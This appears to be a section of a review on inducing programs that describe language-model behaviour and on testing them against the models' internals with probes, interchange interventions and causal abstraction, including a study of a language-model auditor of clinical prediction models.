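When there are many rivals, the most useful input is usually one that splits them evenly. With eight equally probable programs and no noise, three such tests are enough to single out one program, because each test eliminates half of those that remain. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a similar system, which keeps a set of hypotheses and picks experiments on which their predictions disagree. Once its confidence in one mechanism is high enough, it switches to experiments that improve the fit.

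*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026) applied the idea to the product-rating task. Its system, AutoCog, begins with two theories written as programs. Language models design an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, collect the choices, and rewrite the theory that did worse. In one test, one starting theory was that participants follow the best expert, and the other was that they count all votes equally. The simulated participants actually weighted each vote by the expert's reliability. Their choices fell between the two predictions, and AutoCog then proposed the correct rule.

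AutoCog recovered the standard strategies almost perfectly when the simulated choices had no noise, but less well as noise increased. Two unusual strategies, one of which was going against the majority, took 20 rounds to recover instead of 5. Jagadish and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards established theories.

They then ran five rounds with 250 people and again ended with two theories. In one, each person uses a single rule and adjusts how strongly to favour the more reliable experts. In the other, a person switches at random between following the best expert and adding up weighted votes. Both predict better than the theories AutoCog started with, so a further experiment would have to separate them.

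One possible test is to keep adding experts who disagree with the best one. Under the single rule, the chance of siding with the best expert should fall towards zero. Someone who switches rules and follows the best expert 30% of the time should continue to do so at about that rate, however many others disagree.

### A student project that trains a model to probe

A language model might learn to choose good test inputs. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a course project at Stanford University, Tey and Jiang tried to teach this skill to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They trained it to send inputs to a hidden function, look at the outputs and write a Python program that behaves the same way as the function. The model had up to five turns and received a reward for the share of test cases that its final program got right.

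The hidden functions in this experiment were ordinary programs, not language models. On 11 programs the model had not trained on, the average share of correct outputs rose from 0.28 to 0.61 after training. Both figures use the best of the five turns for each program, which inflates them, but the improvement is probably too large to be an artefact of that selection. After training, the model more often tried boundary cases such as zero or an empty list.

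One of the hidden programs converts marks into letter grades, and the model tended to find the right structure with the wrong cutoffs, such as 90 instead of 93 for an A. A single query with a mark of 90, 91 or 92 would expose this error, but ten random examples have a 74% chance of including none of those marks if marks are whole numbers chosen uniformly from 0 to 100.

Tey and Jiang also modelled Gemini 2.5 Flash, but from 100 ready-made queries instead of letting the trained model probe it. When asked to pick its favourite of two numbers, Gemini chose the second one 72% of the time. When asked whether to buy a house, it gave answers that matched this rule in 87% of held-out cases:

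```
yes if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2
```

Here `distance` is the distance to a school. Tey and Jiang do not report how often Gemini answered "no". If it rejected 85% of the houses, a program that always answers "no" would do almost as well. The cutoffs are also doubtful, because a rule with a limit of 160,000 would give the same answer for every house outside a narrow range of prices. Asking Gemini several times about a large house that costs 155,000 would distinguish the two rules, and varying only the distance would show whether that condition belongs in the program.

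## Testing whether a program reflects the model's mechanism

A question about a house that costs 155,000 can distinguish two rules that answer it differently. But the two versions of win-stay-lose-shift always give the same answers, even though one stores the last choice and its result and the other stores only a preference. To find out which version a language model resembles, a researcher has to find the stored information inside the network and change it.

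### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, for the claim that a language model playing rock-paper-scissors predicts its opponent's next move.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program predicts choices in new settings | It predicts play against an unfamiliar bot | Another program may predict the same choices |
| The program predicts responses to changed inputs | Editing the bot's last move in the transcript changes the choice as the program predicts | Other internal steps may produce the same responses |
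| Internal states encode the program's variables | A researcher can read the forecast from the network's activity | The network may not use this information |
| Altering those states changes the choice as predicted | Replacing the forecast makes the model play the move that beats the new one | The change may work through a route the network does not normally use |

Changing one part of an input is more informative than moving to a new setting because the researcher knows what caused any difference. Freedman and Toni did this by deleting single attributes from their drug comparisons. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), the language model must answer with one of six action codes. As a useful precaution, the researchers fix the expected code for each altered prompt before the model responds. They also count how often an irrelevant cue changes the action.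 An induced program can be tested in both ways because its code determines which edits should change the model's decision and which should not.

### Reading a variable with a probe

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small model that predicts some variable from hidden states. To build a probe for the program's forecast of the opponent's next move, a researcher would save the hidden states from many games, label each with the forecast, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the forecast in games not used to fit it, the hidden states contain information about the forecast.

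A powerful probe may compute a variable that the network does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes could recover the whole board from its hidden states, but they were nonlinear, so they may have computed the board themselves. Editing the network gave better evidence that it represented the board. When the researchers changed the hidden states to flip one piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

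A network may also contain information that has little effect on its choices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could identify the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, but altering the network's activity at those squares had no strong effect on its output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a similar result in language models that reason before answering. In an exploratory test, swapping internal states changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The main steering experiment failed its checks, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from it.

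### Swapping a variable between two runs

An interchange intervention copies part of a hidden state from one run of a network into another. The researcher then compares the second run's output with the program's output after the corresponding swap.

A program might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, storing whether there is a 1 to carry, and then adding the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64, it carries 1 and outputs 91. For 18 + 11, it carries nothing, so using that carry in 27 + 64 changes the output to 81. If a network uses the same carry variable, it should also output 81 when a researcher copies the matching part of its hidden state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

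The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network L and the program H as sets of variables, with rules that compute each variable from others. They require a translation τ from the network's states to the program's states, and a translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the program, so that

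τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the program.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns every program variable its own part of the network. That part is rarely a separate group of neurons, because trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the hidden state, which amounts to choosing new axes for the same space, and looks for a few axes that carry the variable. The researcher then swaps the values on those axes and rotates back.

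### A worked test of an opponent model

Suppose researchers have evolved a program for a language model whose weights are public. The program forecasts the opponent's move, then scores each available move by adding the move's entry in a value table to the points the move would earn against that forecast. It applies softmax with β = 1 to the scores. Using half the games, the researchers search the model's hidden states just before it names its move and find a part that encodes the program's forecast. They then pick two of the remaining games and copy that part of the hidden state from one into the other.

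| | Forecast | Value table | Program's most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | scissors | no preference | rock (0.94) |
| Game B | rock | 5 extra points for scissors | scissors (0.72) |
| Game A with B's forecast | rock | no preference | paper (0.94) |

Under the usual scoring, playing rock, paper or scissors against rock earns 0, 3 or −1 respectively. After the swap, the probability of playing paper is therefore exp(3) / [exp(0) + exp(3) + exp(−1)], or about 0.94.

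This pair of games makes a good test because neither would lead to paper by itself. The language model should still play rock if the swap has no effect, and scissors if the researchers have accidentally copied the whole decision. It should play paper only if the swap changes the forecast alone. As a control, the researchers could copy the forecast from a third game where the forecast is also scissors. The model should then still play rock.

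Average accuracy over many pairs can hide where the program fails. If the program describes the network correctly for 90% of games, and a swap fails whenever either game is among the other 10%, the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Failures spread randomly over all games could give the same figure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead looks for groups of inputs within which every swap works, which would show where the opponent model applies.

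Nobody outside Google or OpenAI could run this test on Gemini 2.5 or GPT 5.1, because the companies do not publish the weights. Of the four language models that Wang and colleagues studied, only GPT OSS 120B has public weights, and its evolved program has one of the smallest opponent models.

### Cognitive variables inside language models

In 2024, researchers had already looked for the variables of a fitted cognitive model inside a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice earned nothing but determined which rewards the second could earn. Q-learning handles this by adding the value of the next situation to the prediction error:

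δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q(now)

The parameter γ sets how much future rewards count in Q-learning. A model with γ fixed at zero, so that future rewards don't count, fitted Llama's choices less well than full Q-learning, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,864 against 2,729 (lower is better).

To look for δ inside Llama, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The feature that best matched δ, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with it. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama did worse at the game and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Setting the feature least correlated with δ to zero did not make the choices less like those of Q-learning.

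This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than the swap in the opponent-model example. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the feature. Deleting the feature shows that Llama's play depends on it, but deleting any signal about rewards might harm its play in a similar way. Demircan and colleagues also set the feature to a strongly negative value, and activity in later layers then matched Q-learning less closely. A more specific test would give the feature the value it has after a larger reward than expected and check whether Llama's next choice changes by the amount Q-learning predicts.

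The closest recent work to the opponent-model test is by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play several games, including a repeated two-action game, against an opponent that picked each action with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and all earlier moves. A linear probe on the hidden state estimated the opponent's probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked.

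Sobotka and colleagues then tested whether the probes, rather than the language models, were computing the variables by fitting an equally simple predictor to the raw information in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's probabilities, since counting earlier moves gives a good estimate. It stayed near chance on two harder variables, the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, so the language models must have processed the prompt to represent them. The probe evidence is therefore weakest for the opponent's probabilities, the variable that most resembles the three-entry opponent models in the evolved programs.

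The language models also made poor use of the information. Pushing a hidden state towards a different belief about the game (steering) had only a weak effect on their actions. Choosing the best action for the beliefs that the probes read would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. A program that forecasts the opponent's move and always plays the best reply would therefore describe these models badly, even if they do contain a forecast.

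Error signals need the same scrutiny, because a signal that looks like a prediction error may not affect what a model writes. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence pattern over another, such as "gave her the book" over "gave the book to her". Verb bias varies by degree, so they edited language models' internal representation of it towards chosen values, and the models' preferences shifted accordingly. They also found error signals that could have driven learning from the prompt, but these had no causal role in what the models went on to write.

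*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons" whose activity encodes how much reward a model can expect. The researchers trained their probe with temporal-difference learning, the method behind the δ equation above. This supports the claim that language models represent expected value, but it doesn't show that they learn it through temporal-difference learning, because the researchers chose that method to train the probe.

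### Testing programs found by automatic search

In all of this work, researchers chose which variables to look for. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) likewise starts from a proposed causal model of how a language model tracks what characters believe, and tests it with interchange interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and that earlier researchers proposed a few by hand.

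Program induction could supply the candidates, but Wang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and LeGris and colleagues have not yet tested their programs inside the language models whose behaviour the programs reproduce. Hayes and colleagues did intervene, replacing attention heads with automatically written programs, but each program described a single head. Decompilation also uses interventions, but it starts from the weights of small transformers instead of an agent's choices.

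To test an evolved program, researchers could look in the network for only the quantities the program uses at the moment of choice. For the Gemini 2.5 Pro program, these are its forecast, its fixed tendencies and three of the 27 entries in its value table. The test would not need to establish how the network computes these quantities from the transcript.

The program's value table and opponent model both record the opponent's habits, so the network might have one variable where the program has two. If a swap fails, the researchers would have to decide whether the whole program is wrong or only the way it divides up the information. Testing several programs from the search, including some with different variables, would therefore make more sense than testing only the one with the best score.

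Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a program without identifying the program. They compare the networks' hidden states, along with those of altered versions that should work the same way. To check the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its numbers. The average similarity score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A comparison like this could show whether two language models with nearly interchangeable evolved programs also work alike internally.

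### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Swapping internal states can distinguish between programs that always make the same choices, but more than one program may still fit the results. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One program for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

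Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR programs on a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both programs passed every interchange test, and between them they could fit into the network in 159 ways. Starting from the network instead, the researchers found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of 536 possible interpretations of each part's logic.

The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of ways to fit a program into a network rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn many different tasks, so they might have less ambiguity per task, but nobody can check them exhaustively.

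Allowing complicated translations makes the test meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some translation matches the two. They also got perfect scores on the test from untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. A flexible translation, like a nonlinear probe, can itself perform the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network.

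*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that limiting the translation to linear maps is not enough to ensure that a program reflects the model's mechanism. This limit had seemed reasonable because simple rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained network. But a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a hidden state, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that pushes the output towards a particular answer. Swapping the combined feature then changes the output as expected, even though the network never connects the two directions in normal use.

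They demonstrated this with a made-up English rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a feature that made the verb appear to depend on the subject's gender.

A more troubling example is the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers had proposed as a real variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 2026 study found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state that controlled the carry in swaps. But deleting it only lowered Llama's accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, so Llama evidently relies little on this part to add. The researchers caution that the deletion isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

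The opponent-model test has the same weakness. The supposed forecast might combine a direction that records the bot's recent moves with one that makes the word "paper" more likely. Copying this combination from game B would then make the network play paper even if it never makes a forecast.

Reversing the rules of the game could show whether a feature represents a forecast of the opponent's move or simply favours one response. If scissors now beats rock, a forecast of rock should lead the language model to play scissors, while a feature that simply favours "paper" would still produce paper. The researchers would have to reuse the feature they found in the ordinary game, because a new search might find another false one. They would also need a language model that plays well under the reversed rules, which some models struggle to do.

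Researchers disagree about how much these false features matter. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can work through pathways that are normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make an explanation false. They also argued that an explanation found this way is still useful if it predicts and controls what the network does. *Parasite Features* answers that joining causally unrelated directions misrepresents the network even when it gives good control.

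Geiger and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived translation, because the translation lets researchers control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. A good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs that weren't used to find it. For example, if a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are of shapes or faces, and does so by comparing the relations, the child should also be able to do it with arrows.

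This makes prediction in new settings more important than its ranking as the weakest kind of evidence suggests. Accurate prediction alone is little evidence of mechanism, but testing it can reveal that a successful swap depended on a translation fitted too closely to the original inputs. The strongest case for a program would therefore combine all four kinds of evidence.

### Using a program as a description

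A program can be useful even if nothing inside the network matches its steps. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make identical predictions but describe a system in different terms. Engineers can use either without deciding which is closer to reality. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a language model will exploit a repetitive opponent needs reliable predictions, but may not need to know that a forecast is located in layer 34.

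For an agent that uses tools, matching the program to the network may not be the right goal. Part of what a program describes can come from the harness, as in Cho and colleagues' state machines, so searching the network's weights would not find it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn about a model without seeing inside it. The audited models were logistic regressions, two kinds of tree-based model and small neural networks, not language models, and all predicted death or disability after a stroke. The auditor, a language model called GPT-6 Astra, could submit invented patients and see only the predictions.

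Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left eight others clean. Some flaws made a model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor audited each model three times, using a prompt that described these three kinds of problem but did not say that any had been planted.

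GPT-6 Astra wrote a surrogate formula for each model, and these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions on average. An analyst's simpler formulas accounted for 95.9%. These figures measure how closely the formulas match the models' outputs, not their internal computation. Access to the weights raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1% for the two neural networks on which Liu and Yang tried it. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's formulas, so they were better suited to checking by computer than to reading.

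GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 flawed models three times and found the planted flaw in 23 of them, missing only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three audits of a model always agreed. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing the three kinds of flaw and had given it a list of known risk factors.

The auditor also reported many false or minor problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but too small to meet the threshold, while 164 had no detectable basis in the model. Still, the auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. Further queries can test every reported problem, so software could remove the weak ones before a doctor reads the list.

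Language models would be much harder to audit this way. The stroke models accepted 25 numbers and always gave the same prediction for the same patient. A language model accepts any text, so even a very large set of queries could miss a rule that applies only after an unusual phrase.

Whether a description is enough also depends on how it will be used. The equations that Han and colleagues fitted to kidney estimates could show a hospital that a language model adjusts its answers for race, and the hospital could then stop using the model for those estimates. An engineer who wanted to remove the adjustment by editing the network would need to know which internal states produce it, which the equations don't show.
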